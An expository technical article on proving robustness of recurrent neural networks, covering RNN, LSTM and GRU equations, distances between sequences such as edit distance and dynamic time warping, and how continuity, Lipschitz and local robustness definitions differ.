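# Verifying the robustness of recurrent neural networks as a property of distances between inputs and outputs

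## What recurrent networks compute and what verifying them means

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The sequence may be a sound recording, a sentence, a pen stroke or the readings of a sensor. A feed-forward network takes one input of fixed size and passes it once through a stack of layers. An RNN applies the same layer at every step, so the same weights work for sequences of any length. Verifying the robustness of an RNN means proving mathematically that small differences between inputs always lead to small differences between outputs. "Small" has to be defined for both inputs and outputs, and for sequences there are several reasonable definitions that give different results.

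The simplest RNN has two equations:

```
h_t = φ(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)
y_t = W_out h_t
```

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output. Training fixes the matrices W_h, W_x and W_out and the vector b. The function φ acts on each coordinate separately. It is usually tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The computation starts from an initial state h_0, often the zero vector.

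The user of a recurrent network can keep the output of every step or only the last one. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, call these uses sequence-to-sequence and sequence-to-point. A spam filter that reads an email word by word needs one answer at the end, while a translation system needs a whole sequence. The equations are the same for both uses, but the robustness claims differ. A disturbance can greatly change the outputs in the middle of the run and fade before the end, and a claim about the final output would miss it.

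### A network small enough to run by hand

One very small network will serve as the standing example. Its input and hidden state are single numbers, and its output is the last hidden state:

```
h_t = ReLU(a·h_{t-1} + x_t),   h_0 = 0,   output h_T
```

T is the number of steps, also called the horizon. With a = 0.9 and the inputs (1, −0.5, 0.2), the run goes as follows:

```
h_1 = ReLU(0.9·0 + 1)     = 1
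h_2 = ReLU(0.9·1 − 0.5)   = 0.4
h_3 = ReLU(0.9·0.4 + 0.2) = 0.56
```

Raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 changes the states to 1.1, 0.49 and 0.641, so the output rises by 0.081, which is 0.1 × 0.9². The disturbance shrinks by a tenth at each later step. With a = 1.1 it would grow by a tenth instead. ReLU can also remove a disturbance entirely. If the first input is 0.5, the second state is ReLU(0.45 − 0.5) = 0, and raising that input to 0.55 leaves the output at 0.2. So even in this simple example, the sensitivity depends on the weight, the length of the sequence and the particular input.

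Substituting each state into the next gives

```
h_3 = ReLU(a·ReLU(a·ReLU(x_1) + x_2) + x_3)
```

which is a three-layer feed-forward network with the same weight a in each layer. This rewriting is called unrolling, and it works for any RNN once the number of steps is fixed. A network with 100 hidden units and 50 steps unrolls into 50 layers and 5,000 hidden values, all governed by one set of weights. Unrolling lets verifiers borrow methods from feed-forward networks, though not without changes. Those methods typically assumed that the whole input enters at the bottom layer, as Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, pointed out, whereas an unrolled RNN takes in a new piece of input at every layer. There is also a price: each unrolled network has one fixed length, so a proof for 50 steps does not cover the 51st.

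### Gates: the LSTM and the GRU

In a plain RNN the trace of an early input passes through W_h once per step, and over a long sequence it tends either to vanish or to explode. The gradients that drive training do the same. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 was an answer to this problem. It carries a second vector, the cell state c_t, and controls it with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale other vectors coordinate by coordinate. With the time index shifted to match the equations above, the version in De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, reads:

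```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_{t-1} + b_g)    candidate
c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t-1} + i_t ∘ g_t            cell state
h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and ∘ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate how much of the new candidate is added, and the output gate how much of the result appears in h_t. If a coordinate's forget gate is 0.9 and its input gate is near zero, it keeps nine tenths of its content at each step, as the small network does with a = 0.9. But the LSTM recomputes its gates at each step from the current input and the previous state, so a disturbed input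 can change both what the network stores and how long it keeps it.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2014, manages with two gates and a single state:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)               forget gate
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + R_r h_{t-1} + b_r)               reset gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + R_g (r_t ∘ h_{t-1}) + b_g)    candidate
h_t = f_t ∘ h_{t-1} + (1 − f_t) ∘ g_t              hidden state
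```

The GRU weights the candidate by 1 − f_t, which many texts write as z_t and call the update gate, while the LSTM uses an independent input gate. The GRU's reset gate scales the old state inside the candidate, and there is no output gate or final tanh. Each new GRU state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range never leaves it, which is useful to a verifier. An LSTM's forget and input gates can both be close to 1, and then the cell state can grow by almost 1 at every step.

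Both designs are harder to analyse than the plain RNN because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. In i_t ∘ g_t, disturbing the input changes both factors at once. Ko and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity and count it among the main obstacles to verifying such networks.

### Where recurrent networks are in use

Since 2017, transformers, which process all positions of a sequence in parallel during training, have displaced RNNs as the default for language. RNNs are still used elsewhere. In control engineering, De Carli and colleagues describe gated RNNs as the reference neural models for nonlinear system identification, which means learning how a physical system behaves from records of its inputs and outputs. One of their test cases is a very small drone. Hamelbeck and Schiffer train RNNs to predict the levels in a system of connected tanks, for possible use in controllers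 that plan by running such a model forward. RNNs have also long been used on signals, to recognize handwriting and speech.

RNNs suit small devices because the memory needed to run one does not grow with the length of the sequence. A one-layer GRU with 32 hidden units reading three sensor channels has 3 × 32 × (3 + 32) = 3,360 weights and 96 biases.

Recurrence has also come back in large models. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, count state-space models, including Mamba, among a new generation of recurrent networks. Many of these networks use an update of the form v_t = a_t ∘ v_{t-1} + b_t, and they can be trained in parallel because a_t and b_t do not depend on the previous state. Without its ReLU, the small network above would have this form.

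### A small change that flips the answer

Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, tested an attack on handwriting recognition that works from the path of the pen tip, stored as a sequence of points. They took handwritten digits of 50 points each and edited them in rounds. Each round adds a point halfway between two neighbours, in a stretch that contributes little to the correct classification, and deletes the point that contributes most. This keeps the length at 50 and largely preserves the drawn shape. They chose the edits using a feed-forward convolutional network, then submitted the edited digits once, without feedback, to a classifier built from LSTMs that read the sequence in both directions. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 70.2%. An attacker with access to the LSTM itself could probably lower the accuracy further,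 since these edits were tuned to a different network.

A standard noise attack that shifts every coordinate by at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 12.4% but left the LSTM at 95.1%. The LSTM would have looked fairly safe if it had been tested only against that noise. Whether the noise or the edits make the smaller change depends on how distance is measured. A single round of editing makes two edits, an insertion and a deletion, but it can alter a long stretch of the sequence when the points are compared one by one, because every point between the two edits moves along by one place.

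Metrics, norms and balls give "small" an exact meaning. A metric assigns a distance to any two objects. The distance is zero only when the objects are identical, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. For example, the number of positions at which two words of equal length differ is a metric, and the distance between "cart" and "card" is 1. A norm measures the size of a single vector. The Euclidean norm of (3, 4) is 5, and its maximum norm, the largest coordinate ignoring sign, is 4. Every norm yields a metric, the size of the difference between two vectors, but some metrics, like the one on words, don't come from a norm. A ball is the set of all objects within a given distance, the radius, of a centre. If the distance between two sequences is their largest difference at any step,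 the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, −0.5, 0.2) contains every sequence whose first entry is between 0.9 and 1.1, second between −0.6 and −0.4, and third between 0.1 and 0.3.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is robust, for a chosen distance on inputs and a chosen distance on outputs, if close inputs always give close outputs. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, leave the choice of both metrics open and note that robustness depends only on the function a network computes. Two RNNs that compute the same function are therefore equally robust, even if their weights are quite different.

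### Testing and verification

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the usual reason for proving that a network is robust rather than correct. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody can write down exactly which images show a dog. Robustness avoids this problem because it only compares the network's outputs on different inputs. However, a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, so robustness does not guarantee that the labels are correct.

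Testing a network on chosen inputs can find a failure, while verification covers every input in a set and can prove that no failure exists. For example, we can ask whether the output of the small network with a = 0.9 stays above 0.3 for every sequence in the ball just described. Only about one in 26,000 of those sequences violates the claim, so a test on a thousand random ones would find no failure about 96% of the time. Verification can instead use the fact that a is positive, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. The lowest output therefore comes from the lowest inputs, (0.9, −0.6, 0.1), and it is 0.289, so the claim is false and that sequence is a counterexample. The same argument proves that the output stays above 0.28 for every sequence in the ball. A better search than random sampling would also have found the counterexample quickly, but no search could prove the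 0.28 bound just by failing to find a violation.

Researchers developed attacks on RNNs well before they developed ways to prove robustness. In 2019, Ko and colleagues listed eight earlier lines of attack on recurrent networks for text and speech, and presented their own method as the first to measure the robustness of RNNs with a guarantee.

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it always settles the question with a proof or a counterexample. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead call a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a search for attacks that reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete, though not sound. For a sound verifier the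 two definitions nearly coincide, because any answer other than "true" from a verifier that meets the second definition implies that the property is false.

Soundness also depends on whether the proof covers the network's equations or the program that runs them. The equations above use exact real numbers, but a computer rounds, and the result depends on the order of operations. In standard double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0 and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 as 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave one way in exact arithmetic and another on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Their theoretical argument applies even to a plain sum of numbers, so it also applies to recurrent networks. A proof of robustness for an RNN's equations therefore holds for the running program only with a separate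 argument about rounding.

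## Distances between sequences, and how the choice changes what counts as small

The LSTM in the handwriting experiment performed well with noise at every point but badly with inserted and deleted points. A proof about either disturbance needs a distance under which that disturbance is small. In the definitions below, x = (x_1, …, x_T) and x' are two sequences whose elements are numbers or vectors, and ‖·‖ is a norm on single elements (the absolute value for numbers).

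### Comparing step by step

For two sequences of the same length, the simplest distances compare each step of one with the same step of the other:

```
per-step maximum    max over t of ‖x_t − x'_t‖
summed Euclidean    √( Σ_t ‖x_t − x'_t‖² )
Hamming             number of steps t at which x_t ≠ x'_t
```

The per-step maximum suits a sensor with a fixed tolerance, since a ball of radius 0.1 contains sequences in which every reading is off by 0.1. The summed Euclidean distance limits the combined change across the whole sequence. With 100 steps and a radius of 0.1, one reading can move by 0.1 or all of them by 0.01. The Hamming distance models faults that affect few steps but can change those steps by any amount, such as a corrupted data packet. Even a Hamming ball of radius 1 contains sequences with one reading off by a million. *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (Henzinger,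 Otop and Samanta, 2014) also uses a graded version that adds up a penalty for each pair of differing letters, so that confusing m with n can carry a smaller penalty than confusing m with x.

All three distances compare each step only with the step at the same position in the other sequence, so a single missed reading near the start shifts every later reading and can produce a large distance, as the edits to the handwritten digits did.

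### Edit distances

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. It suits text, where the usual norms do not directly apply, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it satisfies all the axioms of a metric. Wagner and Fischer published an algorithm for edit distances in 1974 that takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths. It builds up the answer from shorter pieces. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i elements of x and the first j elements of x', then

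```
D(i, j) = the smallest of
    D(i−1, j) + g                   delete x_i
    D(i, j−1) + g                   insert x'_j
    D(i−1, j−1) + c(x_i, x'_j)      replace x_i by x'_j, or keep it
```

Here g is the penalty for a gap (an insertion or a deletion), and c is the penalty for a replacement. The Levenshtein distance has g = 1, and c = 1 for any two different elements.

Setting c(u, v) = ‖u − v‖ and keeping the gap cost g fixed gives the Needleman–Wunsch–Sellers distance, or alignment distance. It allows for small errors in the readings as well as missing and extra ones. *Distances for Comparing Multisets and Sequences* (Bolt, Lunagómez and Nemeth, 2022) proves that it is a metric. A ball with a radius below g contains no sequence with an insertion or deletion, while a ball of radius g contains sequences with an extra element of any size, because the gap cost does not depend on the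 inserted element. A replacement never costs more than 2g, since one can delete the old element and insert the new one.

Adding the norm of each inserted or deleted element to the distance removes that loophole. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses this variant, the ERP distance, to compare the sequences of real-valued vectors inside a text classifier. The ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance when each element is a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single 1 that marks a character) and the norm is the maximum norm. However, inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance, so (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) are at distance zero. Bolt and colleagues also list the ERP distance as a metric, but it is a metric only if no element is zero.

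Another approach counts what two sequences share. A subsequence is what remains after deleting some elements and keeping the rest in order, as (1, 3, 5) remains from (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Huang, Fang and Kasai (2020), in *LCS Graph Kernel Based on Wasserstein Distance*, compare paths of different lengths in this way. Writing |x| for the length of x and ℓ(x, x') for the length of the longest common subsequence, the distance is

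```
d(x, x') = 1 − ℓ(x, x') / max(|x|, |x'|)
```

This distance measures missing and extra elements relative to the sequence's length. Deleting one element gives a distance of 0.2 in a sequence of five and 0.01 in a sequence of a hundred, so a ball of fixed radius allows more edits as sequences get longer. Elements have to match exactly, so a reading of 0.3001 does not match 0.3. Exact matching is reasonable for words or event codes, but rarely for raw sensor data.

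The formula is a metric, but dividing a distance by the length does not always give one. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015) notes that the Levenshtein distance stops being a metric when divided by the longer length. For example, going from "ab" to "ba" takes two edits, which gives 2/2 = 1, but going through "aba" gives only 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which violates the triangle inequality. The common-subsequence distance from "ab" to "ba" is 1/2, so it satisfies the inequality for these three words.

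### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping began as a tool for recognizing spoken words, where one speaker holds a vowel longer than another. It pairs every element of x with at least one element of x' and the reverse, starting with the two first elements, ending with the two last, and never going backwards. The distance is the smallest total difference over all such pairings:

```
D(i, j) = ‖x_i − x'_j‖ + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )
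```

Unlike the edit recursion, the dynamic time warping recursion has no gap penalty. One element can pair with several, and only the differences in value between paired elements add to the distance, so repeating an element adds nothing. The sequences (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are different but at distance zero, so dynamic time warping is not a metric.

The triangle inequality fails as well. The distance from (0) to (0, 1, 1) is 2, but the distances from (0) to (0, 1) and from (0, 1) to (0, 1, 1) are 1 and 0, which add up to only 1. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives this counterexample with every number raised by one. Lemire (2008) showed in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* that the failure gets worse with length. For example, a sequence of 101 zeros is at distance 0.01 from the same sequence with a single 0.01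 in the middle, which is at distance 0 from the sequence with 0.01 everywhere except for a zero at each end. But the distance from the all-zero sequence to that last sequence is 0.99.

How often the triangle inequality fails depends on the data. Lemire generated 100,000 triples each of white noise, a standard set of artificial shapes, and random walks, with 100 points in every sequence. The noise and the shapes produced no violations. Among the random walks, 20% of triples violated the inequality when the distance added absolute differences, and 15% when it took the root of summed squares. An earlier group had found no violations in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. Taking the largest difference along the pairing instead of the sum restores the triangle inequality, but repeating a value still adds nothing to the distance.

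For verification, I would expect the free repeats to cause more trouble than the triangle inequality.

The small network with a = 0.9 returns 1 for the input (0, 1) and 1.9 for (0, 1, 1). The distance between the inputs is zero but the outputs differ by 0.9, so no multiple of the input distance can bound the output difference. Only a network whose output never changes when an element repeats could satisfy such a bound. A claim that the label stays the same can still hold, because both outputs may lie above the threshold for an alarm.

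Users of the method often limit the warping by pairing only steps that are at most w steps apart. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses w = 4 for windows of 50 readings. The limit caps how far a held value can stretch, but the distance is still not a metric unless w = 0, which gives the ordinary step-by-step distance.

A definition of robustness does not need a metric. Henzinger and colleagues require only that the distance is never negative and is the same in both directions. Without the triangle inequality, however, results cannot be chained, because two successive changes of size 0.1 can produce a total change much larger than 0.2.

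### One spike, changed in three ways

Take x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), a single spike in a quiet signal. The table gives its distance to three other sequences: one with the spike one step earlier, one with 0.01 added at every step, and one with no spike.

| Distance from x | Spike one step earlier: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 added at every step | Spike removed: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step maximum | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
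| Summed Euclidean | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.022 | 1 |
| Hamming | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Levenshtein | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Common subsequence | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Alignment, gap cost 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

Whether the early spike or the added 0.01 is the larger change depends on the distance. Under the per-step maximum, moving the spike is a hundred times as large a change as adding 0.01. Under the common-subsequence distance, adding 0.01 is the largest possible change, because no element of the new sequence equals any element of the old one.

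The alignment distance can rank either change as smaller, depending on the gap penalty g. Moving the spike takes one deletion and one insertion, for a distance of 2g, so it is the smaller change when g is below 0.025. The order also depends on the signal's length. In a longer signal, the early spike still gives a distance of 0.8, but the added 0.01 contributes 0.01 per step and gives a larger distance once the signal exceeds 80 steps.

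A spike is the hardest case for step-by-step distances. When a signal varies slowly, a per-step ball of moderate radius covers small timing errors. For example, shifting a sine wave of height 1, sampled at 100 points per cycle, by one step changes each reading by at most 0.063.

### The factor of √T

The per-step maximum and the summed Euclidean distance are related by

```
per-step maximum  ≤  summed Euclidean  ≤  √T × per-step maximum
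```

This assumes that both distances use the same norm for a single step. They are equal when the sequences differ at only one step, and the larger is √T times the smaller when the sequences differ by the same amount at every step.

A proof for one distance therefore gives a proof for the other, but going from Euclidean to per-step distance shrinks the radius. If a label is the same for all sequences within Euclidean distance 1, it is also the same for all sequences within a per-step distance of 1/√T, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. A proof for the per-step distance holds for the Euclidean distance at the same radius, because every Euclidean ball lies inside the per-step ball of equal radius.

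The small network with a = 0.9 shows how much the conversion can lose. A disturbance at step t reaches the output multiplied by at most 0.9^(T−t). If every step moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most ε(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is less than 10ε for any length. If instead the summed Euclidean distance is at most ε, the output moves by at most ε√(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 2.3ε. Both bounds are good ones, but converting the Euclidean bound into a per-step bound multiplies it by √T:

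| Steps T | Direct per-step bound | Bound converted from Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.10ε | 4.14ε |
| 100 | 10.0ε | 22.9ε |
| 10,000 | 10.0ε | 229ε |

The network is no more sensitive at 10,000 steps than at 100, so all of the growth comes from the conversion. The worst disturbance of a given Euclidean size is concentrated in the last few steps, while the worst one under the per-step maximum affects all steps equally. No disturbance can do both, but the converted bound has to allow for one that does. Bounding the per-step distance directly avoids this problem, and using a distance that discounts older steps can also avoid it.

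### Distances between outputs

Many networks compute a score and then turn it into a label. The anomaly detectors that Liu and colleagues study score each window of readings and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The natural distance between two scores is the absolute difference. Between two labels, it is the discrete distance, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.02 apart, but their labels are 1 apart, the maximum. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are 0.3 apart, but the distance between their labels is 0.

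A bound on how much the scores can change can guarantee that the label stays the same. If the winning class leads every other by 0.4 and every score changes by less than 0.2, the label cannot change. However, the scores can change a lot while the label stays fixed, so a guarantee about the label does not bound the scores. Under a step-by-step distance on real-valued inputs, labels cannot be robust everywhere unless the network gives every input the same label. Somewhere between a normal input and an anomalous one, the label must change between two inputs that are arbitrarily close.

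When the output is also a sequence, we have to choose a distance for it too. Henzinger and colleagues describe a machine that turns aaaa into aaaa and baaa into bbbb. Changing the first letter of the input changes every letter of the output, however long the word is, so no fixed multiple of the Hamming distance between inputs bounds the Hamming distance between outputs. The small network with a = 1 behaves the same way if we take all its hidden states as the output: it turns (0, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 1). The Hamming distance grows from 1 to 4 and the Euclidean distance from 1 to 2, but the per-step maximum is 1 for both inputs and outputs, so by that measure the change has not grown.

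Dantsin and Wolpert propose three pairs of distances for RNNs, each for a different disturbance:

| Disturbance | Distance on inputs | Distance on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations | Per-step maximum, fixed length | Per-step maximum, fixed length |
| Deletions and insertions | Common subsequence, any length | Per-step maximum, fixed length |
| Both together | Alignment, any length | Alignment, any length |

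Using the alignment distance for both inputs and outputs makes sense when a network returns a sequence. Suppose the network copies its input. If the spike in x arrives a step early, so does the spike in the output, and the alignment distance is 0.8 for both. If we measured the outputs with the per-step maximum instead, they would be 1 apart, and the network would look sensitive to timing even though it only copies its input.

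The pair for deletions and insertions is harder to use with real-valued inputs. Replacing the spike with 1,000 leaves the common-subsequence distance at 0.2 but raises the final output of the small network, with a = 0.9, from 0.81 to 810. A network with bounded outputs avoids this problem. Another difficulty is that continuity holds trivially for this pair, because every sequence other than x is at least 1/(|x| + 1) away from x.

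### When a proof is true and useless

Suppose a verifier proves that a spike detector gives the same label to every sequence within a per-step distance of 0.1 from x. If the sensor is accurate to 0.1 and its clock is exact, this proof is what an engineer needs. If the clock can be off by a step, the proof is still correct, but it does not cover the sequence with the early spike, which is at distance 1 from x.

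Enlarging the ball to radius 1 makes things worse, because the larger ball also contains the sequence with no spike. A detector could then pass the test only by giving the same label with and without the spike, so a working detector would fail. The last column of the table shows that this problem is common. Under the Euclidean, Hamming and Levenshtein distances, removing the spike is a smaller change than moving it by one step. Under the per-step maximum, the common-subsequence distance and the alignment distance with a gap cost of 0.4, the two changes are equally large. Of the seven distances, only dynamic time warping has a ball that contains the sequence with the early spike but not the one with no spike.

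Liu and colleagues make a similar case for dynamic time warping, and they tested their defence with attacks that retime the signal. They measured detection by the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed anomalies and false alarms. On a set of spacecraft data, an undefended detector scored 0.694 under attack. A version with guarantees for ordinary norms scored slightly lower, at 0.672, and one with guarantees for warping scored 0.784. On the other three data sets the norm-based defence helped, raising the score from 0.253 to 0.392 on one of them, but the warping-based defence did better each time. The attacks went well beyond the average radius either method certified, so these results do not contradict any proof. They suggest that guarantees for the wrong distance give some protection against retiming, but not reliably.

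Dynamic time warping can also miss important differences, because repeating a reading adds nothing to the distance. In a heart monitor, the network may need to detect a long pause between two beats, which appears in the recording as a flat reading repeated many times. Without a limit on the warping, a recording with a dangerous pause can be at distance zero from a healthy one, and a proof of robustness would then show that the network cannot distinguish them.

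## Continuity, Lipschitz constants and local robustness told apart

Even with distances chosen for inputs and outputs, "close inputs give close outputs" has several exact meanings. A claim may concern one input or all of them, and it may limit how far the output moves or only describe how it behaves under very small disturbances. Below, f is the function the network computes, d_in is the distance between inputs, and d_out is the distance between outputs. The symbol δ always denotes an input distance and ε an output distance, although many verification papers swap them.

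### Five definitions

Dantsin and Wolpert count an RNN as robust if its function is continuous at every input:

```
for every input x and every ε > 0
there is a δ > 0 such that for every input x':
    if d_in(x, x') < δ  then  d_out(f(x), f(x')) < ε
```

For any input and any output tolerance, however small, there is some positive distance around the input within which the output stays within the tolerance. That distance may be tiny, and it may differ from input to input. These networks can run forever on some inputs, so the definition covers only inputs on which the computation stops.

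Uniform continuity has the same ingredients in a different order:

```
for every ε > 0
there is a δ > 0 such that for all inputs x and x':
    if d_in(x, x') < δ  then  d_out(f(x), f(x')) < ε
```

In words: for each output tolerance, a single safe distance works for all inputs.

K-Lipschitz robustness puts a number on the relation:

```
for all inputs x and x':
    d_out(f(x), f(x')) ≤ K · d_in(x, x')
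```

A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some constant K, its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. Henzinger and colleagues adopt this definition for machines that rewrite words. Earlier work on such machines required proportional change only for input disturbances up to some maximum size. Henzinger and colleagues dropped that limit because it may be unknown in practice.

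(δ, ε)-robustness fixes both numbers in advance:

```
for all inputs x and x':
    if d_in(x, x') ≤ δ  then  d_out(f(x), f(x')) ≤ ε
```

This means that any two inputs within δ of each other give outputs within ε of each other. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls a property of this kind global robustness, because it relates pairs of inputs and has no reference input.

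Local robustness of a label concerns one input x_0 and a radius r:

```
for every input x':
    if d_in(x_0, x') ≤ r  then  label(x') = label(x_0)
```

A network is locally robust at an input sequence if every sequence within distance r of it gets the same label. Most verification tools for neural networks check this property for one input sequence at a time.

### Which implies which

A K-Lipschitz function is uniformly continuous, because δ = ε/K works for every input. A uniformly continuous function is continuous at every input, because the same δ works at each one. Neither implication holds in reverse.

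The small network with a = 1 is continuous but not uniformly continuous if it reads sequences of any length. Here the distance between two sequences of equal length is their largest difference at any step, and sequences of different lengths are infinitely far apart. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) treats arrays the same way. For non-negative inputs the network returns their sum, so raising each of T readings by δ raises the output by Tδ. Around any one sequence, δ = ε/T keeps the change in output within ε. But no single δ does this for every length, since even δ = 0.001 can move the output by 10 when T is 10,000.

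A network that takes the square root of each non-negative reading and returns the last root is uniformly continuous but not Lipschitz. The roots of two readings differ by at most the root of the distance between the readings, so δ = ε² works for every input. But changing a reading from 0 to 0.0001 changes its root by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and this factor grows without limit as the change from 0 shrinks.

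A function is K-Lipschitz exactly when it is (δ, Kδ)-robust for every δ. Robustness at a single δ doesn't guarantee even continuity. Rounding to one decimal place is (0.05, 0.1)-robust, since numbers within 0.05 of each other round to values at most 0.1 apart, but it isn't continuous, because the output jumps from 0.2 to 0.3 at 0.25. Multiplying by 100 is continuous and 100-Lipschitz but not (0.05, 0.1)-robust. In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they compared properties of inputs and outputs instead of raw values. With a constant of zero, their Lipschitz condition is equivalent to robustness at every radius, which is in general strictly stronger than robustness at a single radius.

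One compromise, used by Chaudhuri and colleagues, is to let K depend on the length of the input. They call a program N-Lipschitz, where N is the size of its input. By that standard the summing network is robust, with K = T. They describe continuity alone as a weaker definition of robustness, since e^x is continuous but hugely amplifies errors. In *Proving Programs Robust*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues do not count e^x as robust at all, because they let K depend on an input's size but not on its value. But if K may grow with length in any way, the small network with a = 1.1 also counts as robust, even though its K grows exponentially.

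When labels are compared with the discrete distance, continuity at x_0 is equivalent to local robustness at x_0 with some positive radius, because an output tolerance below 1 forces the labels to match. Uniform continuity is equivalent to Lipschitz robustness, because it gives a single radius r that works for all inputs. Any two inputs with different labels are then more than r apart, which makes the label function 1/r-Lipschitz.

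### Four definitions around a single input

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compared four definitions of robustness that researchers use, often implicitly, when they train image classifiers. All four concern the inputs x' within a radius δ of one data point x_0, and they apply unchanged to sequences.

| Definition | What must hold for every x' within δ of x_0 |
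|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The probability of the correct class is above a threshold η |
| Standard robustness | The outputs for x' and x_0 differ by at most ε |
| Lipschitz robustness | The outputs differ by at most L times the distance from x' to x_0 |

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with ε = Lδ. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5; below that, another class can have a higher score. The Lipschitz robustness in this table is weaker than the K-Lipschitz property above, because it compares x' only with x_0. An output that oscillates rapidly can satisfy it, as long as the oscillations get smaller as x' approaches x_0.

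Standard and classification robustness are independent, since scores and labels can change separately. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. A drop to 49% violates only classification robustness, and a jump to 91% violates only standard robustness. They recommend avoiding both classification definitions, because an ambiguous digit ought to change its label under a small disturbance. That advice suits networks whose scores somebody reads, but the owner of an alarm that either sounds or stays silent needs to know when the label can flip.

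Casadio and colleagues also trained small networks for the different properties and checked them with a verifier on 200 clothing images and 200 traffic sign images from the test sets. Networks trained for standard robustness satisfied it on 65.8% of the clothing images and 24% of the signs. Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on 100% and 97%, but none of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. They conclude that training for a stronger property helps with verifying a weaker one.

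The chosen numbers probably explain part of this result. With a radius of 0.1 and L = 10, Lipschitz robustness allows the output to move by at most 1, while the standard test allowed 10, so Lipschitz training had a target at least ten times tighter. The limit is also strict for images. A clothing image has 784 pixels, and all of them can change at once under the maximum norm, so a score exceeds the limit if its slope at x_0 averages more than about 0.013 per pixel.

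Casadio and colleagues rate Lipschitz robustness as the most desirable of the four and the hardest to interpret, because few people can say what it means for class probabilities to change by at most twice the distance between two images. The constant is easier to interpret with an edit distance. For example, a constant of 0.1 under the Levenshtein distance means that inserting, deleting or replacing one element changes the score by at most 0.1.

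### Where continuity separates nothing

For several natural choices of distance, either every network is continuous or almost none is.

For sequences of a fixed length, under the per-step maximum or the summed Euclidean distance, every plain RNN with ReLU or tanh is continuous, because it is a chain of continuous operations. Requiring a finite Lipschitz constant would not distinguish these networks either, because they all have one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, list a constant of 1 for both ReLU and tanh, and multiplying the constants of chained functions gives a finite bound. LSTMs and GRUs also have finite constants, because the factors in their products stay bounded over a fixed number of steps. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, make the same point about feed-forward networks, except those with attention layers. The networks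 differ in the size of the constant. For 100 steps under the per-step maximum, it is 10 for the small network with a = 0.9 and about 138,000 with a = 1.1.

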